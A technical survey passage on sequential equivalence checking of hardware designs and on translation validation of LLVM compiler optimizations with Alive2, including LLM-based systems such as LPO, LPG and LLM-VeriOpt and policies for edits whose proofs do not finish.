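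Sheeran and colleagues remove such runs by considering only paths that never repeat a state. *k*-induction then always gives an answer for a large enough *k*. The restriction adds a condition for every pair of states on the path, so the number of conditions grows with the square of the path's length. They applied the basic method to circuit blocks at the chip maker Xilinx and found, somewhat to their surprise, that most examples needed only small values of *k*. They also expected some designs to need a far larger *k* than the method could handle. If a design contains an unreachable sequence of states that steps through a 32-bit count while the outputs agree, and then reaches a state in which they differ, *k* would have to exceed four billion.

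### Invariants

A more economical way to exclude 110 is to find a fact about the reachable states and prove it along with the equality of the outputs. Such a fact is an invariant. For the controller, "exactly one state bit is 1" will do. Seufert and Scholl give the three conditions that a useful invariant must satisfy:

1. It holds in the starting state. Here, 001 has exactly one bit set.
2. The outputs agree in every state in which it holds. With exactly one bit set, `s1 OR s2` always equals `NOT s0`.
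3. If it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. Here, 001 leads to 001 or 010, 010 leads to 100, and 100 leads to 001.

A SAT solver can check each condition separately, using formulas that span at most one clock tick. An invariant may include unreachable states, as long as the outputs agree in all of them and none leads to a state outside the invariant.

An engineer who knows that the controller uses one bit per state would think of this invariant at once, but for other designs the checker has to find one. IC3, a widely used algorithm, does this by using failed proofs to identify states to rule out. For edit A, the inductive step fails because of state 110, so IC3 looks for a state that leads to 110 and that it has not yet ruled out. The only predecessor is 011, in which the outputs differ, and IC3 ruled out all such states for the earlier cycles before it moved on to later ones. It therefore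 rules out 110 as well and tries the step again. The step now succeeds, because the only remaining states in which the outputs agree are 001, 010 and 100. IC3 has in effect found the invariant that exactly one bit is set. On larger designs, it tries to generalize from each state it rules out, so that one new condition excludes many states.

A second program can also check an invariant, as in Pnueli and colleagues' method. Seufert and Scholl's checker outputs its invariant as a certificate, and an independent program needs to test only the three conditions, however complicated the search was. They know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that outputs such a certificate. One obstacle is that established checkers rearrange both designs before comparing them, so a proof about the rearranged designs doesn't directly apply to the originals. Seufert and Scholl undo the rearrangement one register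 move at a time and adjust the invariant at each step, so that the certificate applies to the designs the user supplied.

### Matching internal signals

In a design with thousands of registers, the facts that matter most are usually that a register or wire in the original always equals a corresponding one in the edit. These equalities are difficult to prove one at a time because, in a circuit with feedback, each may depend on the others.

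*Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* (Van Eijk, 1998) describes a method that tests many suspected signal equalities together. The method starts by grouping signals from both designs that agree in the starting state and so might always be equal. It then assumes that every suspected equality holds in the current cycle and tests whether each still holds in the next. If one fails, the method splits the group and repeats the test under the weaker assumptions. Each round except the last creates at least one new group, so the process must end. The remaining equalities hold in the starting state, and if they all hold in one cycle, they all hold in the next, so by induction they hold in every cycle. If corresponding outputs are still in the same group at the end, the designs are equivalent.

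For edit A, the basic method proves that all three registers match, but it cannot prove that the outputs match because its assumptions do not exclude 110. Van Eijk adds more signals to the comparison. For each gate that takes its inputs directly from registers, the method adds a copy that computes what the gate will output one cycle later. For the controller, this adds the next cycle's value of `busy` in each design. Assuming that these two values are also equal excludes 110, so the proof succeeds for the same reason that two-step induction does.

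Van Eijk tried the method on standard benchmark circuits after a synthesis tool had moved their registers and heavily rewritten their logic. On average, 54% of the signals in an original circuit still had an equal counterpart in the rewritten one, and the share was 85% when the last round of rewriting was skipped. The method verified most of the circuits in reasonable time on a 99-megahertz workstation, including one with a very deep state space, but failed on two because the representation of their logic became too large. It never declares different circuits equivalent, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove the equivalence of some equivalent pairs. In *SAT-based Verification without State Space Traversal* (2000), Bjesse and Claessen replaced the representation of the logic with a SAT solver and added *k*-induction, which made the method complete.

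Matching matters in practice. When Seufert and Scholl tried *k*-induction on whole equivalence problems, without breaking them into internal equalities, it never succeeded. Their own method feeds suspected equalities into IC3. It drops any that turn out to be false or too hard to prove, and IC3 then tries to complete the proof another way.

Baumgartner and colleagues use the same assume-then-prove scheme in IBM's checker, SixthSense, but with a much wider variety of algorithms. An algorithm that fails on one suspected equality may quickly settle another. Dropping an equality that can't be proved weakens the assumptions behind all the rest, which can make more proofs fail until the checker can no longer show that the outputs match. SixthSense therefore chains together about a dozen kinds of algorithm. Some simplify the combined machine, some search for counterexamples and others attempt proofs.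 A rule-based scheduler learns by trial and error which sequence suits the design.

### How hard the problem is

In the worst case, SEC is much harder than combinational checking. Seufert and Scholl give the standard classifications, which are coNP-complete for combinational equivalence and PSPACE-complete for general sequential equivalence. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no practical limit on time. A combinational counterexample gives one value to each input and register, but a sequential counterexample may be exponentially long. If an edit changes a circuit's behaviour only when a 64-bit counter reaches its last value, the shortest counterexample lasts 2^64 cycles, or more than 500 years at a billion cycles per second.

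Checking a given invariant is only as hard as a combinational check, so the extra difficulty lies in finding one. This is why some changes that look drastic are easy to verify. Retiming, for example, moves registers across logic, and might replace registers `a` and `b` in front of an AND gate with a single register `c` behind it. If retiming is the only change, a tool can work out in polynomial time which moves took place, and each move gives part of the invariant, such as "`c` always equals `a AND b`". If a synthesis tool alternates between retiming and rewriting logic an unknown number of times, checking equivalence is PSPACE-complete again.

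Most practical cases are far from the worst case because the two designs have a common ancestor. Van Eijk points out that engineers develop designs incrementally, so successive versions share much of their structure. Similarly, an edit proposed by a language model often changes only a few expressions in a file. Efe and colleagues found that the final two proofs for a recovered design together took a median of two seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds. Their circuits were small, mostly with a few hundred to a few thousand logic gates.

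IBM's results from 2006 cover much larger designs. Engineers had reworked three processor components by hand, and SixthSense proved the new versions equivalent to the old ones.

| Component | Register bits before | Register bits after | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and scalar unit | 82,151 | 82,165 | 85 minutes |
| Instruction unit | 132,081 | 109,493 | 40 minutes |
| 64-bit multiplier | 1,623 | 2,145 | over 6 hours |

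The vector and scalar unit had almost the same number of register bits before and after, but 17,062 of them had no counterpart in the other version. The multiplier was by far the smallest design but took the longest to check, so size is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Its engineers had moved the pipeline registers and changed part of the algorithm, which leaves fewer internal signals to match. When SixthSense cannot finish a proof, it reports how many cycles from the start it has proved free of differences. A pipeline that screens AI-proposed edits needs a policy for these partial results.

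### Other definitions of the same behaviour

The definition so far assumes a known starting state. Many registers have no reset, because omitting it makes them smaller and faster. These registers hold an arbitrary value at power-on. If the controller powers on in state 000, it stays there forever, so the original never reports busy and edit A always does. Edit A is therefore equivalent to the original only if something resets the controller before its first use.

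Pixley (1992), in *A theory and implementation of sequential hardware equivalence*, built a theory for circuits whose power-up state can't be controlled. It is based on alignability. Two designs are alignable if, whatever states they power up in, some input sequence brings them to a pair of states from which they behave identically. Kaiss and colleagues use a stricter version at Intel. Their tool starts with every register marked as unknown and searches for an input sequence that gives each one a definite value. If it finds one, it checks equivalence from the resulting state. If it doesn't, it stops and reports that the design has no working reset, so that engineers don't spend time on counterexamples caused by initialization problems.

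Singhal, Pixley and colleagues (2003), in *Sequential optimization in the absence of global reset*, object that alignability is too weak a condition for replacing one block inside a larger chip, because the surrounding logic may never send the aligning sequence. They had seen real designs in use before anything activated the reset line. They propose safe replacement, which requires that for every state in which the new design might power up, and every input sequence, the old design has some power-up state that produces the same outputs. The surrounding logic then cannot detect the change. This condition is one-way, a form of refinement, because the new design may have fewer possible behaviours than the old one. A weaker variant, delay replacement, requires the match only after a given number of cycles. Retiming often satisfies delay replacement but not safe replacement. Edit A satisfies neither,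 because once it is in state 000 it stays there however many cycles pass.

IBM chose the simpler definition, which assumes a known starting state. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the reset state is normally available and that simulation uses the same one. They add that proofs from a known state scale to tens of thousands of registers, while methods for unknown states were mostly limited to hundreds or a few thousand. Efe and colleagues use a similar definition. After one reset cycle, the two designs' outputs must match in every later cycle, whatever the inputs and even if further resets occur.

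Some useful edits change when an output appears. For example, adding a register after `busy` to shorten a slow path delays the signal by one cycle, so ordinary SEC returns a counterexample as soon as `start` is 1. A checker can allow for a fixed delay of *d* cycles by comparing the original's output at cycle *t* with the edit's output at cycle *t* + *d*. This only requires *d* extra registers after the original's output in the combined machine. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes this practice at Intel, where the engineer states the latency of each version before the check. Such a proof does not show that the rest of the chip can tolerate the delay.

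Other designs mark their outputs with a "valid" signal, and the data matters only when that signal is on. For example, switching off the clock to an idle unit may freeze its output at an old value where the original would have computed a new one. The checker can then raise the flag only when the outputs differ while the original marks them as valid. It must also compare the two valid signals, because otherwise an edit that marks outputs as valid at the wrong time could pass.

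Engineers can restrict the inputs in a similar way. Baumgartner and colleagues, for instance, exclude instruction codes that never occur, or compare a new design with its predecessor only in backward-compatible mode. Each restriction narrows what the proof covers, and a wrong one can hide a real fault.

### Tools and the rewrites they handle

The main commercial tools for SEC are Cadence's Jasper, Synopsys's VC Formal and Siemens's SLEC, which largely use the methods described above. Sheeran's *SAT-based verification* lists Jasper, IBM's SixthSense and Intel among the early users of bounded search and SAT-based induction. Cadence's Conformal and Synopsys's Formality are best known for combinational checks between RTL and netlists.

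Among open tools, Yosys translates Verilog into a form that other programs can analyse, SymbiYosys runs bounded checks and *k*-induction on the result, and ABC combines synthesis with equivalence checking. Efe and colleagues used ABC as their main checker and repeated 152 of its proofs with *k*-induction and IC3. The repeat checks confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five.

The type of rewrite largely determines which check an edit needs and how likely the proof is to finish:

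| Rewrite | Combinational check | Sequential check |
|---|---|---|
| New logic between unchanged registers | works well | works well |
| Logic that is correct only in reachable states (edit A) | false alarm | works if the tool finds an invariant or a suitable *k* |
| Registers moved across logic | cannot pair the registers | works well, but less so if the logic also changes |
| Clock switched off for idle registers | often a false alarm | works well, sometimes only on valid outputs |
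| Pipeline stage added or removed | cannot pair the registers | works once the engineer states the delay |
| New arithmetic algorithm | often slow | often slow |

Before comparing two designs, ABC can push all registers in both as far towards the outputs as they will go. If moving registers was the only change, the registers usually end up in the same places, but a small additional change can prevent this. Seufert and Scholl give an example in which a synthesis tool moved two registers and then regrouped two neighbouring gates. That regrouping is enough to stop the registers from lining up, so the checker has to prove equivalence another way. On circuits that had gone through such combined changes, Seufert and Scholl's method was competitive with ABC and far ahead of rIC3, a general-purpose checker that had won two recent competitions.

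Designs that are too large to check whole must be checked in parts, because the combined machine is about twice the size of one design. KiranKumar and colleagues prove the largest blocks first, then treat them as black boxes while checking the rest. Within a block, they look for intermediate points that should be equal in both versions and prove those before the outputs. They also split the inputs into cases. For a set of arithmetic operations, this let Intel compare each new version with one it had already proved correct. The comparison took less than an hour on one computer, whereas proving every operation afresh had taken three to five days.

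## Equivalence and refinement in compilers

Equivalence checkers also exist for software. The compiler system LLVM translates languages such as C, C++, Rust and Swift into a common intermediate representation (IR), optimizes it, and turns it into machine instructions. Alive2, a free translation validation tool, compares an IR function before and after a change and tries to prove that the change is safe. Researchers built it to catch mistakes in LLVM's optimizations, but it can check a language model's edits in the same way.

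Unlike the hardware checkers, Alive2 doesn't require the two versions to behave identically, because compilers may change what a program does where the language leaves its behaviour undefined.

### Undefined behaviour

Some operations have no sensible result, such as dividing by zero or reading through a pointer that points nowhere. A language could define a fixed response, but programs might then have to check for the bad case every time. C and LLVM's IR instead leave the behaviour undefined. If a program performs such an operation, anything may happen, and the compiler may optimize as if the program never performs one.

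The IR also has a milder form of undefined behaviour, called "poison". For example, a signed addition produces a poison value when its result is too large to store. Arithmetic on poison produces more poison, but the program as a whole becomes undefined only if it uses poison where it needs a definite value, such as in choosing a branch. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) explains that this lets the compiler calculate something early, such as by moving it out of a loop, without risking undefined behaviour if the program never needs the result.

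Compilers often replace the test `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is a signed 32-bit number, with "true". If `x` is 2,147,483,647, the largest such number, a typical processor wraps the sum around to a negative number and the test is false. The replacement is still valid if the addition has a flag marking it as never overflowing, because the original result for that input is then poison, which the compiler may replace with any value. Without the flag, the IR defines the addition to wrap around, so the replacement is wrong.

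The right relation between the old and new versions is therefore refinement. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* defines it by three cases, which must hold for every input:

| Old version | What the new version may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, but not trigger undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, and not trigger undefined behaviour |

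If the old version never reaches the first two cases, refinement is the same as equivalence. Safe replacement, the condition for circuits without a reset, is one-way like refinement.

### An edit that is valid in one direction

Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give a small example with signed 16-bit numbers:

```
Version A:   return x / y

Version B:   if y == 0: return 8888
             return x / y
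```

Replacing A with B is a valid refinement, because refinement requires only that the old version allow whatever the new one returns. The versions agree whenever `y` is not zero. When `y` is zero, A is undefined, so B may return anything, even a strange answer like 8888.

Replacing B with A is invalid because B returns 8888 when `y` is zero, while A has undefined behavior in that case. Alive2 rejects the edit and gives `y` = 0 as the counterexample. A model prompted to speed up B could easily propose this edit, since it removes a comparison and a branch. Tests that never set `y` to zero would still pass.

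Other failures are harder to see. One LLVM optimization changed the order in which four 8-bit numbers were added, from `((a + b) + c) + d` to `(a + c) + (b + d)`, but kept the flags that mark the additions as never overflowing. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original's running totals are 0, 100 and 0. The new version begins by adding 100 and 100, and the sum exceeds the 8-bit maximum of 127 and gives poison. Alive2 found the error, and the fix was to drop the flags from the new version. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs, even though LLVM normally passed those tests.

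### From two functions to a solver query

Alive2 translates both functions into formulas for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver does the same job as a SAT solver but also accepts richer expressions, such as arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. For each value a function computes, Alive2 builds one expression for the value and another for when it is poison. It also builds an expression for when the function has triggered undefined behaviour. Where two branches meet, it joins their expressions with an if-then-else.

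For the division example, the conditions for undefined behaviour are:

```
A is undefined if:   y = 0, or (x = -32768 and y = -1)
B is undefined if:   x = -32768 and y = -1
```

A and B are both undefined when the result of the division is 32,768, which does not fit in a signed 16-bit number. To check the edit from B to A, Alive2 uses the solver to search for an input on which A is undefined and B is not. Setting `y` to zero meets this condition, so the edit fails.

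There is no such input in the other direction, so Alive2 runs further queries. These check whether the new version can return poison where the old one returned an ordinary value, whether the two can return different ordinary values, and whether the new version can leave memory in a state that the old one did not allow. If the solver rules out every such case, the edit is a refinement. Separate queries are easier for the solver than one large formula, and they let the user see which condition failed.

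The queries become harder when the code can give several results for the same input, for instance because it reads memory that nothing has written to. The full condition is then:

```
for every input and every output:
    if the new version can produce the output from the input,
    then the old version can too
```

Either version may be able to produce several outputs for the same input, depending on choices the language leaves open. To refute an edit, the solver has to find an output that the new version can produce and show that no choice would let the old version produce it. This is harder than finding a single set of values that satisfies a formula, and the solver sometimes stops without an answer.

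### Loops, memory and calls

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and ignoring any run that would need more. The check is bounded by loop iterations instead of clock cycles, so an edit that fails only on a later iteration will pass. If an optimization merges 32 iterations into one, Alive2 needs 64 copies of the old loop's body to cover two iterations of the new one.

Memory operations are difficult to check because the checker often cannot tell what a pointer points to. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without other information, the checker must consider that each read or write might touch any object that exists at the time, which gives the solver many cases. The 2021 version of Alive2 reduced the work by assuming that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, which is false if the caller has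 passed on their addresses.

Alive2 checks one function at a time, so it cannot check optimizations that work across functions, such as copying a function's body into its caller. It treats a call to another function as an unknown operation that may change memory and return anything, but that behaves the same way when called again in the same situation. An edit may therefore remove a duplicate call but may not add a new one.

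Lopes and colleagues tested how much these limits matter on 36 publicly reported LLVM bugs that others had found. Alive2 caught 29. Five of the seven misses came from the assumption about local variables, one involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations. The researchers also ran Alive2 while compiling five real programs, with a one-minute limit on each solver call. Of roughly 24,400 changed functions, it proved 22% correct and found 84 failures. It ran out of time or memory on 24%, and 53% used features it did not support.

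Short arithmetic edits do much better than that, but the gate still has to reject every edit that Alive2 cannot prove correct. Alive2 is designed to raise no false alarms, so when a counterexample depends on a feature it only approximates, it reports the approximation instead of an error. A gate that rejected edits only when Alive2 found a counterexample would accept the edits in all of these cases.

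The solver can fail even on simple arithmetic. For unsigned numbers, `(x / y) * y` is never larger than `x`, but Alive2 failed to prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Trivet, the system in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, proved it in under six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes the proof and the proof checker Lean checks it, so this requires no more trust in the model than having it propose edits.

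Trivet proved all 30 edits in a set of valid loop-free edits, half of them chosen because they were hard for Alive2, while Alive2 proved 20. Trivet also proved edits for numbers of every width at once, and used induction to replace some simple loops, with the model supplying the invariant. On the 15 easy edits, it typically took about eight minutes, compared with less than a second for Alive2. It does not yet handle memory or floating-point numbers.

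### Finding optimizations that LLVM misses

*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model and Alive2 to look for optimizations that LLVM misses. It focuses on peephole optimizations, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a better one. LLVM has many handwritten rules for these, but developers keep finding gaps.

LPO starts from code that LLVM has already optimized, so any improvement it finds is one that LLVM missed. Within each stretch of code without branches, it collects instructions that depend on one another and wraps them in a small function whose arguments are the values they need from outside. It discards duplicates and any sequence that LLVM can improve in isolation. This produced more than 800,000 distinct sequences from 14 well-known open-source projects, including Linux and the database Redis. The small functions suit both the checker and the model, which struggled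 to find improvements in whole files.

For each sequence, LPO asks the model for the best equivalent version and then proceeds as follows:

1. LLVM's optimizer reads the proposal. If it finds a syntax error, the message goes back to the model. Otherwise the optimizer tidies the code.
2. LPO compares costs. It keeps a proposal that has fewer instructions or a lower estimated running time, or that costs the same but looks different, since a different form may allow later improvements. Otherwise it moves on to the next sequence.
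3. Alive2 checks refinement. If it finds a counterexample, LPO sends that to the model.
4. If Alive2 proves the proposal correct, LPO saves it for a person to examine.

The model gets at most two attempts. The comparison of instruction counts comes before the proof because counting instructions takes much less time than running a solver. In hardware, the corresponding comparison requires synthesis, so it may not be the faster step.

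One success came from a Rust function that limits numbers to the range 0 to 255:

```
before:   x < 0 ? 0 : umin(x, 255)
after:    umin(smax(x, 0), 255)
```

Here `umin` returns the smaller of two unsigned numbers, and `smax` returns the larger of two signed numbers. The new version uses one fewer instruction. The model, an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, found the right idea immediately but wrote `smax` as a basic instruction, and LLVM's IR has no such instruction. After seeing the error message, it called the built-in function of that name instead, and Alive2 proved the result correct.

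Xu and colleagues tested LPO on 25 missed optimizations reported after the models' training data ended. LPO recovered 22 of them, compared with 15 for Souper and 3 for Minotaur, two programs that search systematically for better instruction sequences. LPO's total combines five runs of each of six models, and Souper's combines several settings. The best single model found 21 over its five runs and averaged 15.6 per run, or 10.4 without feedback from the tools. Souper missed many of the others because it does not support the instructions they use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably find more.

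In eleven months of occasional searching, LPO also found 62 optimizations that Xu and colleagues reported to LLVM as new. The developers confirmed 28 and had already fixed another 13. They declined three, including one that would have blocked a more valuable optimization and one that was too specialized. Alive2 only checks that a rewrite is correct, so it could not have been used to predict those decisions.

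The fixes affect a lot of code but have little effect on speed. One of them changed 2,476 IR files from 68 projects in a standard collection. When Xu and colleagues ran a benchmark suite with the fixes most likely to affect it, every difference was within 2%, small enough to be measurement noise. They also found no significant difference between versions of LLVM a year apart, and LLVM is a mature compiler.

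### Turning one rewrite into a rule

A rewrite that works for one set of constants is of little use to a compiler, which needs rules that cover many programs. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, built a system called LPG to make this step. For example, with `^` for exclusive or and `&` for bitwise and, it might start from this rewrite:

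```
((x ^ 173) & 94) ^ 57   becomes   (x & 94) ^ 53
```

The constants look arbitrary, but 53 is equal to `(173 & 94) ^ 57`. The general rule is:

```
((x ^ C1) & C2) ^ C3   becomes   (x & C2) ^ C4,
provided that C4 = (C1 & C2) ^ C3
```

LPG first asks the model to replace constants with symbols and state the conditions those symbols must satisfy. It then tries to let parts of the expression be any value with the necessary property, loosen the conditions, and extend the rule to other bit widths. Each candidate must pass Alive2 and reduce the number of basic processor operations in a simulation.

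LPG uses refinement to check whether a new condition is looser than the old one. It writes each condition into the code as an assumption, so any input that violates it triggers undefined behaviour. A version with a looser condition is defined on more inputs, so it refines the stricter version, just as B refines A in the division example. If the reverse refinement fails, the new condition is strictly looser rather than a rewording of the old one.

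LPG generalized 90 of 102 real optimizations. It generalized 74 of the 81 that involve only integers, while Hydra, an earlier system that searches for rules without a language model, generalized 35. LPG generalized 12 of the 16 floating-point rewrites, where details such as the difference between +0 and −0 can make a rule incorrect.

The proofs behind these rules vary in strength. Alive2 needs specific bit widths, so LPG extends an integer rule by checking each width up to 64 bits separately. If a check times out at an earlier stage, LPG halves the widths, for instance from 16 bits to 8, and tries again. A proof for 8-bit numbers does not establish the rule for 16-bit ones, so a candidate that passes only at reduced widths has a weaker guarantee. Trivet's proofs cover all widths at once, so they could remove this limitation.

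A proved rule has a practical advantage over a proved edit. Once a developer adds the rule to LLVM, the compiler applies it wherever its conditions hold, without a model or a solver. The developer still has to implement the rule correctly.

### Training a model on the checker's verdict

In LPO and LPG, Alive2 filters the proposals of an already trained model. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Alive2 to train the model. It trains Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with three billion parameters, to do the work of LLVM's main peephole optimizer on whole functions.

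The method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a function, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the group's average. The basic score is:

```
score = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

t = 1 if the answer has the required format, otherwise 0
a = 1 if Alive2 proves the answer correct, otherwise 0
m = 1 if the answer exactly matches LLVM's own result, otherwise 0
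b = similarity of the text to LLVM's result, from 0 to 1
```

A well-formed but wrong answer scores between 1 and 2, one proved correct scores at least 2, and an exact match scores 4. The similarity term gives the model something to learn from early on, when most answers fail. The terms that compare the answer with LLVM's result also discourage the model from returning its input unchanged, even though an unchanged input is always correct.

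Training with this score alone did not work well enough, so Fang and colleagues collected the model's mistakes from that attempt, along with Alive2's error messages. They then trained the model on examples that each contained a wrong answer, its error message and a correction. A second round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model both for correct code and for predicting what Alive2 would report. In the final round, the model no longer had to imitate LLVM. Its score depended on estimated speed, and an answer received no reward unless Alive2 proved it correct and it was faster than the original.

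Fang and colleagues tested the result on 4,386 functions that they had kept out of the training data:

| Output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct, with changes | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved correct, but a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Compiles but behaves incorrectly | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Does not compile | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| No verdict | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Training raised the share of functions proved correct from 73.2% to 89.9%. These percentages understate the improvement because the untrained model mostly copied its input. The optimized functions were an estimated 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized ones, close to the 2.39 times that LLVM's handwritten optimizer achieves, and the compiled code was 17% smaller on average. Where the proof failed, these figures count the original code. The trained model beat LLVM's optimizer on 20% of functions and lost on 23%,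 so using the better result for each function gave a 17% gain over that optimizer alone. All the speed figures were estimated by adding up a typical delay for each instruction, not by running the programs.

Fang and colleagues also tested the method only on short functions for which Alive2 had proved LLVM's own optimization correct, so the success rate could be lower on other code.

Training makes the gate more productive because fewer proposals are wasted, but the gate is still necessary. Among edits that compiled, changed the code and received a verdict, the share that were wrong fell from about one in five to one in seventeen. But the trained model attempts many more edits, so the share of all outputs that compile and misbehave rose slightly. Without a check, a program with 100 such functions would contain about five wrong ones. LLM-VeriOpt therefore keeps the original code whenever the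 proof fails. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) follows a similar policy with a model trained on proved examples. Alive2 checks every rewrite the model makes in use, and the model tries again if the check fails.

When Alive2 is used for both training and acceptance, training rewards any incorrect edit that Alive2 passes, and the acceptance check will probably pass similar edits later. Fang and colleagues found a couple of wrong verdicts in their test set, probably caused by loops. They think such cases were rare because peephole optimization seldom restructures loops. The risk would be greater for a model trained to optimize loops.

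## What to do when the checker gives no full proof

The acceptance rule rejects any edit that the checker cannot prove equivalent to the original. This keeps out wrong edits but also loses correct ones, because checkers often stop without an answer. Kubavat (2026) measured how often this happens with svcc in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++*. The svcc program converts designs from SystemVerilog, the modern form of Verilog, into SystemC, a C++ library for simulating hardware, and then tries to prove that both versions behave alike. Across 16 open-source code bases, 1,185 converted modules matched their originals in random simulation, but svcc proved only 600 of them equivalent. Many of the other 585 are probably correct too.

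### Five outcomes

An equivalence check can end in five ways:

| Outcome | What it establishes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input sequence makes the outputs differ | Measure the edit |
| Refuted | A specific input sequence makes them differ | Reject the edit and send the model the counterexample |
| No difference up to a bound | The outputs agree for the first *n* cycles | Depends on the policy |
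| Timeout | Nothing | Reject the edit or try another method |
| Tool error | Nothing, and the edit may not be the cause | Find out what the tool could not handle |

svcc reports these outcomes separately. It first attempts a proof by induction. If that fails, which can happen even when the conversion is correct, svcc searches for a real difference in the first eight cycles after reset. If it finds none, it reports "bounded", which counts as a pass only if the user has explicitly chosen to accept bounded results. If the solver gives no answer here either, the result is "inconclusive" and counts as a failure. Designs with features that the checker does not model, such as a second clock, get a separate "not covered" result.

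Treating an inconclusive check as a proof can let wrong designs through. WolFEx, an older program that recovers arithmetic formulas from netlists, returns "true" if its checker finds no counterexample before time runs out. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTLREX* that this does not establish equivalence. Their system, which does the same job with the help of a language model, reports a timeout as "unknown". It also treats the result as inconclusive if one checking engine finds two circuits equivalent and another finds them different.

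The right response to a tool error depends on its cause. In *SpecLoop* (2026), one model writes a specification for an RTL design, another rebuilds the RTL from that specification, and a checker compares the result with the original. If the checker cannot read the original, the loop stops, because no new version could pass. If the rebuilt code does not compile, the model gets the compiler's message and tries again. After a timeout, the system first requests another rebuild. If the timeouts continue, it assumes the specification is at fault and requests a better one. That assumption is a guess, since some designs are hard to check even when their specification is clear.

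### Rejecting or accepting unproved edits

Chang and colleagues follow the strict policy of accepting only edits that have a full proof. Their pipeline therefore discards correct edits whose proofs take too long.

These losses are uneven because some designs take much longer to check than others. *ReVEAL* (2025) lists the times for checking 128-bit multipliers that a synthesis program had optimized. Two of them differ only in the final adder. The check took 1.6 seconds with a simple adder that passes each carry from one bit to the next, and 965 seconds with a faster adder that works out the carries in parallel. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) allows 60 seconds for the equivalence check when testing whether agents can improve existing designs. At least 15 of the multipliers in *ReVEAL* took longer than that. A strict gate with a short time limit therefore favours cautious edits and can reject restructuring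 that would have made the circuit faster.

The lenient policy is to accept an edit unless the checker refutes it. This keeps more good edits but no longer guarantees that the design matches the original, and the risk grows over a long search. The pipeline keeps whichever candidates measure best, and leaving out some of a circuit's function often saves area, so a faulty edit that is too complicated to check could beat every correct one. If later versions are still checked against the original, a full proof of one restores the guarantee for that whole design. However, the checker will probably also time out on any version that still contains the complicated edit.

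Three other approaches can save some of the unproved edits:

| Approach | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the design in parts | Work to divide the design, and fewer possible edits across the boundaries | Full equivalence, if the parts cover the whole design and every assumption has a proof |
| Accept a bounded proof | A risk of faults that appear later | Equivalence for the first *n* cycles |
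| Check while the program runs | Time on every run, and a second copy of the code | Correct results in the runs that the check covers |

### Proving the design in parts

Suppose a design has two blocks, and the first sends a value to the second. Tang and colleagues justify checking the blocks separately as follows. Let `T` and `F` be the original blocks, `B` and `G` their replacements, `x` the design's input and `t` the value passed between the blocks:

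```
first block:    T(x) = B(x)           for every x
second block:   F(x, t) = G(x, t)     for every x and every t
so:             F(x, T(x)) = G(x, B(x))   for every x
```

The second proof treats `t` as a free input, so it holds for any value the first block sends. The same argument extends to any number of blocks. Each proof is smaller than a proof of the whole design, which can save a great deal of time on hard problems.

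The argument fails if a replacement block is correct only for some input values. In the three-state controller discussed earlier, replacing `s1 | s2` with `~s0` is correct only because exactly one state bit is always 1. A check of that line alone succeeds if it assumes this condition, but someone must also prove that the rest of the circuit always satisfies it. Otherwise, the acceptance gate may let through an edit that fails in the complete design.

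Assumptions can also support each other in a circle. Suppose registers `a` and `b` copy each other on every clock tick. One edit removes logic that matters only when `a` is 1, on the assumption that `b` is always 0. Another removes logic that matters only when `b` is 1, on the assumption that `a` is always 0. Each assumption supports the other, but both are false if both registers start at 1. An inductive proof avoids this mistake because it also checks the starting state.

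RTLREX rules out circular arguments by using a relation between signals only after proving it. If it splits a proof by the settings of some control bits, the cases must cover every combination, and the finished parts must cover every output bit. Tang and colleagues tested it on 30 netlists without registers. Within its standard time limits, it proved 18 of the recovered designs equivalent to their netlists. It proved the other 12 with more elaborate methods, nine of them by combining smaller proofs. Accepting only designs proved within the standard limits would have meant rejecting these 12 correct ones.

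The largest netlist had 91,584 logic gates and computed the sum of 13 products. To connect it to the short recovered formula, RTLREX built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the netlist's structure but replaced the final summation with a more regular network of adders. An ordinary combinational check could match the netlist with this circuit because the two shared so much structure. An arithmetic method then matched the intermediate circuit with the formula.

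The arithmetic method treats bits as the numbers 0 and 1 and replaces logic gates with polynomials. For example, a circuit that adds bits `a` and `b` produces a sum bit `s` and a carry bit `c`:

```
s = a XOR b = a + b - 2ab
c = a AND b = ab
s + 2c      = (a + b - 2ab) + 2ab = a + b
```

The terms containing `ab` cancel, so the proof does not have to search through input values. In RTLREX, the language model proposes the intermediate expressions and circuits. The checkers prove each connection, so a poor proposal wastes time but cannot create a false proof.

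Efe and colleagues use proof by parts to limit the damage from a failed edit. LOCA, their system for turning netlists back into readable RTL, first groups related registers and traces all the logic that determines each group's next values. It gives each piece to a separate agent as a small module, splitting any piece with more than 600 logic gates. If the proof or a simulation fails, the agent receives a counterexample and can retry up to twice. If it still fails, LOCA keeps the original logic gates for that piece.

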